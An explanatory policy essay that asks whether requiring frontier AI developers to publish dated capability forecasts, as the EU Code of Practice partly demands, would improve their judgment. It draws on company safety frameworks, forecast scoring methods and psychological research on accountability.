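# Would requiring AI developers to publish capability forecasts improve their judgment?

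## What a capability forecast is, and who must already make one

A capability forecast is a written estimate, with a date or a probability, of when a developer's AI models will be able to do something dangerous, such as carry out a major cyberattack without human help or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. "Developer" here means one of the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers already sort dangerous capabilities into risk tiers, which are defined levels that call for stated safeguards once a model reaches them, and a capability forecast estimates when a model will reach the next tier.

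Governments have an interest in those dates because stronger protection against model theft, or a system for checking who uses a model, can take months to build. A regulator that learns of a new capability only once the model exists has little time left to act. Developers know more than anyone else about their own training runs, so a legislator might reasonably require them to publish what they expect. It is much less clear how the requirement would affect their forecasts. Developers might reason more carefully because others will read the result, or they might produce cautious numbers with regulators, investors and courts in mind. No study has tested such a requirement on AI developers. The closest working example is a clause in a European code of practice, which does not require publication.

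### The European duty

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, to assess and mitigate the large-scale dangers those models pose. The July 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* adds a duty to forecast, which the Act itself does not contain, in its safety and security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. A developer that signs the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although adherence is not conclusive proof.

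Under Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate goes in the signatory's Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk. The estimate can be a time range or a probability distribution. The signatory must justify it, including the underlying assumptions and uncertainties, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers.

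The developer must forecast when it will have a model, not when it will sell one. Models kept for internal use count, so outsiders may never see the event happen and may have to take the developer's word for its date. The developer also defines the tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the level already reached, so a developer whose model passes its top tier has to define a new one. The Code allows no substitute for tiers for four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each signatory with a model of this class must therefore make at least four forecasts.

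The developer also has to keep its timelines current. It must review its framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if its models' capabilities have changed materially or are likely to. Every revision includes a date, a version number and an explanation of how and why the text changed. After releasing a model, the developer must use its best efforts to gather information relevant to the timelines. A separate Model Report accompanies each release. It describes the techniques the developer intends to use over the following six months and how its future models may differ in capability, but it doesn't have to include dates or probabilities.

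The Code has no form of scoring, and none of its ten commitments requires a developer to compare last year's estimate with what happened. The closest it comes is a clause on safety margins, where Samwald and colleagues list the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties a developer should allow for. A recital also states that the regulator will understand information about future developments as "subject to change". That is fair to forecasters, who ought to revise their estimates, but it also gives developers less reason to make them carefully.

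Developers must give the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it internally. They must publish a summarised version only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove material to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information. The Code lists what the public summary of a Model Report must include, but it has no such list for frameworks. A developer can therefore fulfil the forecast duty by giving its forecast to the regulator, without publishing any dates.

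The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories to the Code in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed the safety chapter, according to the Commission text that AI for Less Suffering quotes. Not all signatories must make a forecast, because the safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. A developer that does not sign the Code must comply with the Act in some other way, and the Act does not require a forecast.

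The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models only on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the Office, calls the earlier approach very cooperative. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their obligations under Article 55, the provision on which the safety chapter is based.

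The signatories have discussed how to produce the forecasts. They meet with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce, whose third meeting, on 27 March 2026, took up the idea of an anonymised forecast for the industry as a whole. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants considered combining estimates from different companies into one overall view. The Code permits developers to use such a figure, but it would not answer quite the same question. An industry forecast concerns when some company will reach a level of capability; Measure 1.1 concerns when this company will. The companies would also need a common definition of the level, and at present each writes its own. (Whether pooled or private forecasts work better is a matter of design that comes up later.)

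The AI Office does not appear to have published a decision on the idea since. The taskforce met again on 17 July. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes discussions of post-release monitoring, copyright, and clauses that let a developer change its safety approach when competitors release unsafe models. That account does not mention forecasting.

The Code also does not specify who inside a company should write the forecast, which could matter a good deal. One of its measures treats a developer as having allocated responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive in charge of monitoring risk management does not also run research or product development. That executive's office might know less about coming training runs than the head of research does, but its forecast might also be less biased by hopes for them. The European Commission's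 *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these responsibilities at length and turns them into a checklist, but developers have no comparable guide to the forecast duty.

### What developers have published

OpenAI (2026) describes its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May, as the publicly available summary of the framework it maintains under the Code, so this document most directly shows what the public gets under the European arrangement. It sets out three risk tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It does not estimate when OpenAI's models will reach any of these tiers or identify which tier current models have reached, so a reader cannot tell which tier the confidential forecast would be about.

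The wording of the tiers would make a published date hard to check. OpenAI's top tier for cyber offence covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Deciding whether a model has reached that tier requires judging what counts as "many" and "hardened", and OpenAI describes its determination as holistic. The company has also treated models as having crossed a threshold, as a precaution, when it could not rule that out. A forecast of when OpenAI will declare a tier reached could therefore differ by months from a forecast of when a model will demonstrably have the capability. The document offers no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

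xAI (2026), in a framework that took effect on 30 June, follows the vocabulary of the Code closely. It includes the forecasting of general trends among the methods the company uses to analyse risk, and it refers to risk tiers for each category of risk. It neither spells out those tiers nor gives a timeline for reaching them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company addresses legal duties that go beyond it in separate documents. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February. The policy lists four thresholds but attaches no date to any of them. The most far-reaching concerns AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic's working test for it is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which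 evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The policy still depends on forecasts. Anthropic undertakes to delay development where necessary if it has built, or "will imminently develop", a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. That promise has no effect until someone at the company judges what is imminent and what is soon. The European Code similarly requires signatories to take measures when it is reasonably foreseeable that risks will soon become unacceptable. Both safety decisions depend on expectations about timing that no outsider can inspect.

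OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic may still have complied with the Code, since the forecasts may be in the unredacted frameworks at the AI Office. Most of what the Code's drafters asked for already had precedents in the industry. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft with company documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of its safety measures. But the three public documents above suggest that developers do not yet routinely publish dated estimates of dangerous capability.

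California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their capability thresholds and how they test models against them, but not an estimate of when a model will cross one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires published frameworks and incident reports, but not forecasts. The European Code, by contrast, requires developers to make a forecast but not to publish it. OpenAI uses a single public document to comply with both the Code and SB 53.

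METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is the best source for what a complete entry might look like. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote it as a template for an imaginary developer. One section covers estimated timelines to higher tiers, with cyber offence as the worked case. The developer fills in a probability of exceeding its current highest tier within a certain number of months, and then the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a distribution. Below these are spaces for the justification, the assumptions and the factors that make the estimate uncertain.

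A developer that enters 4, 12 and 30 months believes there is a 10% chance of reaching the tier within 4 months, a 50% chance within 12, and a 90% chance within 30. METR pairs the form with a testable tier, which a model reaches if it solves, half the time, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR presents its tiers only as examples, and people could dispute whether this one is the right level to worry about. But two people who disagreed about the forecast could still agree on whether it had come true.

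METR also points developers to existing research on forecasting dangerous capabilities, including a 2024 Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which has a section of expert forecasts. So a developer has already published such forecasts, though as research and not as part of its safety framework.

### Forecasts, targets and plans

Much of what developers publish about the future consists of targets and plans rather than forecasts. A forecast is what a company expects to happen. A target is a date the company is trying to meet, which may be earlier than the date it expects. A plan is what the company intends to do, such as the techniques listed in a Model Report for the next six months. A company can sincerely hold all three at once. For instance, it might aim to finish a project in June, expect to finish in September, and plan to hire ten engineers.

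Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of targets. It concerns safeguards, not dangerous capabilities. The company's scaling policy describes the targets as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", against which Anthropic will openly grade its progress. They are meant to be ambitious but achievable, and to force the company to make room for work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. In April 2026, Anthropic marked its goal of launching research projects on unusually ambitious security measures as complete, after choosing two projects and starting work on them.

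Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that these goals are neither commitments nor quite anything else and that "we need new words for things". Asking what would count as failure clears up some of the confusion. A company can miss an ambitious target without having misjudged its prospects, since it may have set the date early on purpose. But if its forecasts repeatedly miss in the same direction, it has either misjudged something or not been reporting what it believes.

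The rules for revising targets and forecasts also differ. Anthropic promises to avoid weakening its roadmap goals merely because it cannot achieve them, which is sensible for a target but would be a mistake for a forecast. A forecaster who learns that a date is unrealistic should change it at once, and any pressure to look steadfast makes the forecast less accurate.

A developer can also attach a forecast to a target. For one roadmap goal, Anthropic states high confidence that it can achieve most of the goal and moderate confidence in the part that involves interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), because those techniques may take longer than a model's release date allows. Readers learn more from this than from the target alone, but numbers would be more informative, since "moderate" might mean 50% to one reader and 75% to another.

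A capability forecast never fully separates prediction from intent, because the developer partly controls the outcome. The developer decides how much computing power to use and which skills to train for, and it can pause. An estimate that a model will reach a capability tier within a year therefore reflects the developer's plans as well as its view of the technology. The European requirement to state assumptions helps if the developer uses it to disclose those plans. Otherwise, a reader who sees the estimate change from one year to two cannot tell whether the science turned out harder or the company changed its budget.

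### How to score a forecast

To judge whether forecasts have improved, we need a way to score them. The simplest widely used measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a developer gives a 30% chance that its model will reach a capability tier by December, and the model does, the score is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. A forecast of 70% would have scored 0.09. If the model had not reached the tier, the 30% forecast would have scored 0.09 and the 70% forecast 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 every time.

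A single score is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event correctly given a 30% chance still happens three times in ten, and the forecast then scores badly. Measuring calibration and discrimination takes many forecasts. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

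A forecaster can be well calibrated but poor at distinguishing events that will occur from those that won't, or the reverse. If three of ten possible events occur, a forecaster who assigned 30% to all ten is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.21, but hasn't helped anyone tell which three to prepare for. Another forecaster assigns 80% to the three that occur and 10% to the rest. These forecasts are underconfident, because everything at 80% happened and nothing at 10% did, yet their average score is a much better 0.019. The second set is far more useful to a developer deciding where to put its security engineers.

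The Brier score has a further property that bears directly on candour. Suppose a developer privately believes the probability of an event is *p* and reports *q*. The score it should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is uncertainty that the developer cannot remove, whatever it reports. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than its belief, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A developer that believes 70% and reports 50% adds 0.04 to its expected score. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore does best to report honestly, but a developer that cares about its share price or a future lawsuit may readily accept the extra 0.04.

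Percentiles like those in METR's template are easy to convert into forecasts that can be scored. Suppose the developer that entered 4, 12 and 30 months has a model that reaches the tier in month ten. The developer gave a 10% chance that the model would reach the tier within 4 months, which did not happen, so that forecast scores 0.01. Its 50% forecast for 12 months scores 0.25 and its 90% forecast for 30 months scores 0.01, for an average of 0.09. A time range without a probability can't be scored this way. If a developer writes only "between six and eighteen months", nobody can know whether it meant to be right half the time or nearly always. The European Code accepts either format.

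The small number of forecasts is a harder problem. A signatory might owe four forecasts and revise them once a year, and a single strong model could resolve several at once. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave ten independent events a 30% chance each, between one and five of them would happen about 92% of the time. A few years of filings from one developer could therefore reveal large errors, but could not distinguish good calibration from fair calibration.

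### Three meanings of better judgment

People who hope that publishing forecasts would improve developers' judgment may mean any of three things. The first is that the people who run a developer would privately form more accurate expectations about their models. The second is that published forecasts would be closer to what the forecasters actually believe. The third is that safeguards would be ready when a model reaches the capability tier that calls for them.

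A duty to publish forecasts can improve a developer's beliefs while making its reports a worse guide to them. Suppose the duty leads a developer to set up a forecasting team, whose work raises the developer's estimate of reaching a cyber tier within a year from 40% to a better-founded 70%. The legal department reads the draft, and the company publishes 45%. This is shading, which means reporting a forecast that differs from one's real belief because of how the audience will react. The company now understands its situation better, but an outsider who saw only the published figure would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

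Developers must start work on safeguards early enough to have them ready when they are needed. METR's example framework requires strong protection against theft before a developer builds a model that reaches the cyber tier, and checks on users' identities before it releases one. If the stronger protection takes nine months to install, and a forecast gives a 10% chance that the model arrives by month 4 and a 50% chance by month 12, the chance that the model arrives before the protection is roughly a third, assuming the probability rises evenly between those points. Because of this risk, the developer should begin at once, even though the median estimate is three months after the protection would be ready.

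A developer can time its safeguards well without a good forecast. It could install every safeguard a year early out of caution and never estimate anything. An accurate forecast, meanwhile, protects nobody if the company files it with the AI Office and carries on as before. The Code connects forecasts to the timing of safeguards to some degree through its rule on risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, but developers initially apply that rule to themselves.

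Evidence is also easier to get for some of the three improvements than for others. Published forecasts can be scored once their dates have passed, and comparing them with what the same developer filed privately would give some measure of candour. In principle, the dates when safeguards and capabilities arrived are on record. Private beliefs are the hardest to find evidence of, although "judgment" most naturally refers to them. A duty to publish affects those beliefs only indirectly, through what people do when they know they will have to show someone else a number.

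## Three views of what a publication requirement would do

Writers fall into roughly three camps on what a publication requirement would do. Some expect it to sharpen developers' judgment. Sceptics expect it to produce safe forecasts that nobody quite believes. Psychologists who study accountability, meaning the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone else, tend to say the effect depends on who the audience is and what happens to people who turn out wrong. Most of these writers were discussing related duties, such as what a developer should disclose before it trains a model, rather than compulsory capability forecasts, so their arguments need some adapting.

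### Publication sharpens judgment

Supporters note that developers already have expectations about their next models, since no company pays for a large training run without some idea of what it will produce. Writing an expectation down turns it into a claim that could prove false, and publishing it lets outsiders look for mistakes in the reasoning. When the forecast date arrives, the developer can see how far off it was and adjust its methods. If all of this happens, the developer will have better beliefs than it would have formed in private.

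Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) comes close to this argument. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess the risks of their models before and during training, as appropriate. Belfield proposes that before training they tell the public, or trusted parties such as their home governments, what capability level they expect and whether it will approach a risk threshold. They would also give the expected length of the training run, the computing power and a description of the data. Readers could check these figures against one another using scaling laws, which are regular relationships between such inputs and a model's performance. If a developer announced a run with ten times the computing power of its last one but expected no gain in cyber capability, it would need to explain why. After training, readers could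 compare the figures with the model's test results.

The check is imprecise. Belfield grants that scaling laws are not an exact science and that surprises happen during training. Two training runs of the same size can also produce models of quite different ability if the developer has improved its methods in between. But an imprecise check can still catch a careless forecast, and a developer that expects readers to check its forecast has a reason to check it first.

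Supporters would also argue that developers who have to write down their assumptions may notice which ones are shaky. A developer can test only models that exist, and must infer from them what the next one will do. That inference may assume that the testers drew out everything the current model can do, or that the next model will stay on trend. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, an article calling for more disclosure, quotes a warning from Google that Gemini could reach a critical capability level for cyber risks in the "next few months". This is a kind of capability forecast, but it gives no probability or specific deadline. A rule requiring both would have made Google decide how likely it thought this was, and by what date.

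Transformer calls for companies to share projections of risk over the coming months and years, along with their plans for limiting it, so that outside experts can judge whether the preparations are adequate. The article gives an example of the scrutiny that publication makes possible. An analyst could not tell from OpenAI's published biological tests of o1-preview whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

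A written record may also show which ways of reasoning deserve trust. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts* illustrates this with old forecasts of artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities. One forecaster, whose median was 2072, started from Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures so far. If each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name counts as a failure, the rule gives an even chance of success after about as many more years as have passed since the workshop. Another forecaster, Kokotajlo, reasoned from how much more computing power developers could add and arrived at 2034. Because both gave their reasons, later readers can compare their methods as well as their dates. However, they were writing voluntarily on an internet forum and had no share price to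 protect.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives an account from inside a developer. Before leading the work on Anthropic's current policy, Karnofsky helped write a report explaining to the board and the public why the company believed it met its own standard for a new level of safeguards. According to Karnofsky, gathering the material from across the company put staff in a much better position to see their weakest points and which parts of the argument mattered most. Later, when someone proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. These effects are close to what supporters of a publication requirement hope for, but the report described safeguards already in place, and Karnofsky does not say that anyone's predictions improved. Karnofsky is also hardly a neutral witness, since the current policy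 calls for more such reports.

### Publication produces defensive numbers

Sceptics argue that a publication requirement would distort companies' forecasts first and then the judgment behind them. A published estimate that a model will soon help novices make biological weapons might prompt a regulator to intervene, and plaintiffs would quote it after an accident. The people who would have to deal with those consequences, including the company's lawyers, would therefore want a say in the text. Forecasters would learn that a number close to other companies' numbers, or to last year's, needs the least explanation. Once the company had published a date, its staff would find reasons to stand by it and come to believe those reasons.

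There is little direct evidence on how lawyers would affect a capability forecast, but Karnofsky describes a comparable pressure. Anthropic's earlier policy would have required the company to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed either of two high thresholds, one for weapons and one for automated AI research. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, but does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund describe the same perverse incentive in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but they are setting out Anthropic's reasons for changing the policy, not adding their own observation.

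That pressure came from the threat of a pause, which the policy tied to a conclusion about an existing model. A forecast usually commits a company to less. The difference is smaller when predicting that a model will reach a tier within months would require the developer to buy expensive safeguards now, as it might under the European Code.

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries about how researchers would be affected by having to write a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to develop or use. They would be arguing for a set conclusion, under pressure to make the company look as good as possible, and they would know that the company probably wouldn't stop if they failed to make the case. Greenblatt prefers a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, including interviews with employees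 about future capabilities. A capability forecast resembles a risk report in that it gives a probability rather than a verdict of "safe", though some developers will still prefer a low probability.

Even a neutral report could do harm. Greenblatt notes that if outsiders embedded in the company compiled it, managers might share less information internally to keep bad news out of it. If managers did the same with forecasts, the company would know less about its own prospects than it would without a publication requirement.

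The expectation that forecasters will copy one another comes from research on finance. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on managing intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) cite work on mutual-fund managers who stay near the consensus because an employer can't fire all of them. A developer that predicts a cyber tier in two years is similarly safe if its competitors predict the same. Tetlock and Mellers also describe forecasters who can't back away from a failed prediction and defend it as fundamentally right, "just off on timing". A developer that used this defence for a capability forecast would be admitting that most of the forecast was wrong, because timing is most of what it had to predict.

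Scoring the forecasts would not necessarily help. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, the managers manipulated the timing of shipments and prepaid for services, at a cost to the firm. Tetlock and Mellers can easily imagine analysts gaming accuracy scores in a similar way, for instance by adding easy questions. A developer could game its score even more simply, because under the Code it defines the tiers it must forecast.

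### The effect depends on the form of accountability

In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Beck (2017) asked the psychologist Philip Tetlock when accountability leads people to decide more carefully. Tetlock replied that accountability almost always affects decisions but that most forms do not improve them. It helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, do not know what that audience thinks, and do not feel pressed to justify something they have already said or done.

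Under those conditions people engage in pre-emptive self-criticism, looking for flaws in their own views before an audience can find them. When they know what the audience wants to hear, they shift their views towards it, sometimes without noticing. When they cannot take back an earlier statement, they engage in defensive bolstering, gathering reasons why they were right and becoming more rigid. Drawing on Tetlock's published work, Beck adds that careful thought is more likely when the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy, and that people who regard an audience as illegitimate may assert their views more vigorously or stop trying. If the same requirement can produce any of these reactions, nobody can predict its effect without knowing who will read the forecasts, what the forecasters have already said, and what will happen to them if they are wrong.

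A yearly public forecast would meet only some of Tetlock's conditions. The developer would know before settling on a number that it had to answer for it, which meets one condition. It could guess some of its readers' views, but investors hoping for rapid progress and officials worried about weapons would prefer different numbers. That conflict might lead a forecaster to think honestly or merely to be vague. Freedom from earlier commitments is the hardest condition to keep. A developer has it, at best, when it makes its first forecast for a tier, because every later forecast starts from a number the company has already defended in public.

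Karnofsky's two experiences fit this account fairly well. The old thresholds attached a heavy penalty to one of the possible answers, while the public report carried mainly a risk of embarrassment. Karnofsky expects Anthropic's new risk reports to be more honest because the company has not committed itself to excessive consequences if it reaches certain conclusions. But both cases come from one company, and Karnofsky, an insider, chose and interpreted them.

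An organisation must also choose what to judge its forecasters on: how they reached a forecast (process accountability), how the forecast turned out (outcome accountability), or a mixture of the two. Tetlock and Mellers report that advocates of process accountability think it unfair to blame analysts for events outside their control. Advocates of outcome accountability reply that people come to follow procedures by rote and put their effort into looking rigorous. The European duty is a form of process accountability because it requires a justification but no scoring. Tetlock and Mellers want organisations to experiment with mixtures, and Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, later found that a mixture made forecasters more accurate than process accountability alone.

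Accountability can also change forecasts without improving them. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are developing nuclear weapons, but who need different amounts of evidence before raising an alarm. A manager who punishes missed threats can make the most hesitant analyst raise alarms sooner. That analyst will then miss fewer weapons programmes but accuse more innocent countries, with no gain in skill. Similarly, a developer that added 15 percentage points to all its forecasts after a scandal would look more vigilant but be no better at telling which capabilities were about to arrive.

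An "it depends" theory can explain almost any result afterwards, so it is useful only if its proponents specify beforehand which forms should work. Tetlock's conditions do this for experiments, but he told Beck that it is hard to extrapolate from the laboratory because people outside it answer to several audiences at once and employ professionals to manage impressions.

### What outsiders would gain

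There are good reasons to publish forecasts even if developers learn nothing from doing so. Belfield recalls that governments used to hear of a powerful new model only when the company announced it in a blog post. With earlier notice, testers could have staff ready when training ends, and national cyber agencies could help protect the training run from theft or sabotage. Schools and employment services could also prepare. Notice matters even more to anyone who wants rules to take effect before a model has demonstrated a dangerous capability, because regulators must then act on some kind of forecast.

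The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* proposes a simpler alternative, in which a developer would tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, measured under its own safety plan, without revealing how it achieved it. The public would learn about an observed capability rather than a predicted one, but too late to build any defence that takes months.

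Publishing a forecast can inform outsiders without improving the developer's judgment. Suppose a developer privately believes there is a 60% chance that its model will reach a cyber tier within a year, and publishes that estimate. The developer learns nothing by publishing it, but a government that had assumed 20% learns a great deal. A developer might also improve its judgment through an internal exercise without sharing the results.

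Readers can learn even from a distorted forecast. If a company always publishes a figure 15 points below its real belief, readers who discover this can add the 15 points back. But they learn nothing if every company publishes 20% regardless of what it believes.

Publication also has drawbacks that private forecasting lacks. Belfield notes that competitors could use a developer's dates to change their own release plans, and suggests weighing that harm against the public benefit for each kind of information. For some purposes, a private filing to the government would work as well as publication. A cyber agency could use such a filing, for example, but a school could not. One would judge the benefit to outsiders by whether they prepared earlier or better, and the benefit to developers by comparing their beliefs with those they would have held without the requirement. A legislator might reasonably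 adopt the requirement for the sake of outsiders alone, but should not then promise that it will improve developers' judgment.

### Where the views part

The three camps disagree about several matters of fact, and the most basic is whether accountability changes what people think or only what they say. Tetlock uses the term "elastic-band shifts" for cases where people move towards their audience's opinion and return to their own once the audience has gone. Researchers can test whether people do this. If people who expect to justify a judgment weigh the evidence better, and keep the improved judgment in private, that favours the supporters of publication. If they change only their public answer, the sceptics are right. Results that differ depending on whether people know their audience's views would support Tetlock's account.

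The supporters' case also depends on forecasters learning from their scores. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that a single round of feedback can substantially improve calibration. The strongest evidence for supporters would be improvement on slow, unusual questions by people who see only a few results, because developers will be in that position. Improvement that takes hundreds of quick questions would help their case much less. If scores rose mainly because forecasters picked easier questions, that would match the sceptics' prediction. If feedback worked only when someone also examined the forecasters' methods, the form of accountability would matter more than the scoring.

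Sceptics predict anchoring, which means staying too close to an earlier number when new evidence calls for a larger change. It leaves a statistical trace. A forecaster who has used all the available evidence cannot know which way the next revision will go, or they would have made the change already. If *p*ₜ is the probability stated at time *t*, then

E[*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ | everything known at time *t*] = 0.

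One revision should therefore not predict the next. If, across many questions, a rise from 20% to 30% is usually followed by a further rise, the forecaster is revising too little each time. Sceptics who blame publication would also have to show that the same people revise their private forecasts faster. If the slow revision stopped whenever a new team took over the forecast, the cause would probably be commitment to the old number, as Tetlock would expect.

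It is also unclear whether incentives would make published forecasts too early or too late. Investors may reward a developer for predicting early breakthroughs, while the cost of safeguards gives it a reason to predict late ones. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, found that accountability can lead people to emphasise information their key constituencies find acceptable over the most accurate information. Errors spread evenly in both directions would support the case for publication, while a consistent bias in the company's favour would support the sceptics. If a company gave investors one date and regulators another, it would matter a great deal who the forecast was for.

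All three camps tend to assume that someone can forecast dangerous capabilities and later establish whether the forecast came true. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives reasons to doubt this. On the risk that humans lose control of AI, Cotra observes that companies do not make standardised claims that others can cleanly verify, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. Karnofsky describes how Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it felt it could no longer argue convincingly that the danger they addressed was small. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, so nobody could have confidently scored a forecast of when that risk would become high.

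Tetlock and Mellers list seven objections to scoring real-world forecasts, and several apply to capability forecasts. A forecast can prevent what it predicts, for instance if an alarmed developer changes its training plans. A developer that exaggerated a danger can argue that missing it would have been worse. Deadlines are somewhat arbitrary, so a capability that arrives a month late can make a good forecast look bad. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that rough measures with known limitations are much better than none.

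That reply would be convincing if forecasters did better than a simple projection of past trends, and if independent judges, given a tier's definition and a model's test results, usually agreed on when the model had reached the tier. If the judges could not agree, no one could show a developer its mistakes, so supporters could no longer argue that developers would learn from the record. Defensive numbers would also go uncorrected, and regulators could hold developers accountable only for their process.

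## When having to justify a judgment improves it

Psychologists have tested accountability in much the same way for more than forty years. They ask two groups to make the same judgments. They promise one group anonymity and tell the other that each person will have to explain their answers afterwards, usually in a tape-recorded conversation. People make their judgments before that conversation, so any difference between the groups comes from expecting to explain them.

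Some researchers count how many sides of a question people consider. Others measure how accurate people are, or whether their confidence matches their accuracy. People often improve on one of these measures but not the others. They can consider more sides of a question, for example, without making better forecasts.

### What people know about the audience

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four disputed policies: affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. Some expected to remain anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the experimenters described as consistently liberal, as consistently conservative, or not at all. Everyone also wrote down their thoughts on each issue, either before or after giving an opinion.

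Trained coders rated the complexity of these thoughts on a scale from 1 to 7. A statement that simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, while one that weighed disgust at certain crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a listener of unknown views averaged 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the anonymous group, 1.66 for those expecting a liberal and 1.76 for those expecting a conservative. People who could not tell which objections to expect criticized their own views in advance and prepared for several. The gain was unlikely to be due to chance, but it was modest, since even this group averaged well below 3.

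People who knew their listener's views shifted their own towards them. On a seven-point scale where higher scores are more liberal, the anonymous group averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal listener averaged 5.49, and those expecting a conservative listener averaged 4.37. Tetlock had reported the same two reactions in an experiment published in 1983.

The 1989 results also bear on whether accountability changes what people think or only what they say. Participants' written thoughts also leaned towards the expected listener's views, even though the experimenters had promised to keep those thoughts confidential. People expecting a liberal wrote down an average of 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 0.78 in the anonymous group. Controlling for the balance of these thoughts reduced the shift in opinions but did not eliminate it. People who had to give an opinion straight away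 hardly shifted. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants had used the time to imagine how the listener saw the issue and had partly adopted that view, rather than automatically flattering the listener.

If the same happened at a developer, it would be harder to detect than shading, because a company that shades its forecast still has an honest estimate somewhere, which an auditor or a court might find. But staff who spend weeks drafting a forecast with a worried regulator in mind might end up with no other estimate.

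Investors and officials would push a developer toward different forecasts. A review of five decades of accountability experiments by Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) lists one by Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000) on this kind of cross-pressure. Its subtitle names two ways of coping: "low-effort evasive tactics and high-effort quests for complex compromises". An evasive developer could publish a range of dates so wide that nobody would object to it. A developer seeking a compromise would have to work out why an investor and a safety official expect different dates, and it might learn something in the process.

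### Before and after taking a position

Accountability had the opposite effect on people who gave their opinions first. Their thoughts were simpler if they expected to defend them, with average complexity scores of 1.39 for an unknown listener, 1.32 for a liberal and 1.47 for a conservative, compared with 1.64 for the anonymous group. They mostly collected reasons why they were right, which is called defensive bolstering.

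Among people facing an unknown listener, taking a position before writing down their thoughts lowered the complexity score by 0.66 points, more than the 0.49 points that accountability had added for people who wrote their thoughts first. This happened even though all the accountable participants knew from the start that someone would question them. Anonymous participants wrote thoughts of about the same complexity in either order, so taking a position first reduced complexity only when people expected an audience.

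Even a developer's first forecast for a risk tier may be influenced by earlier commitments. A chief executive who has promised investors a breakthrough has taken a position before the forecasters start work.

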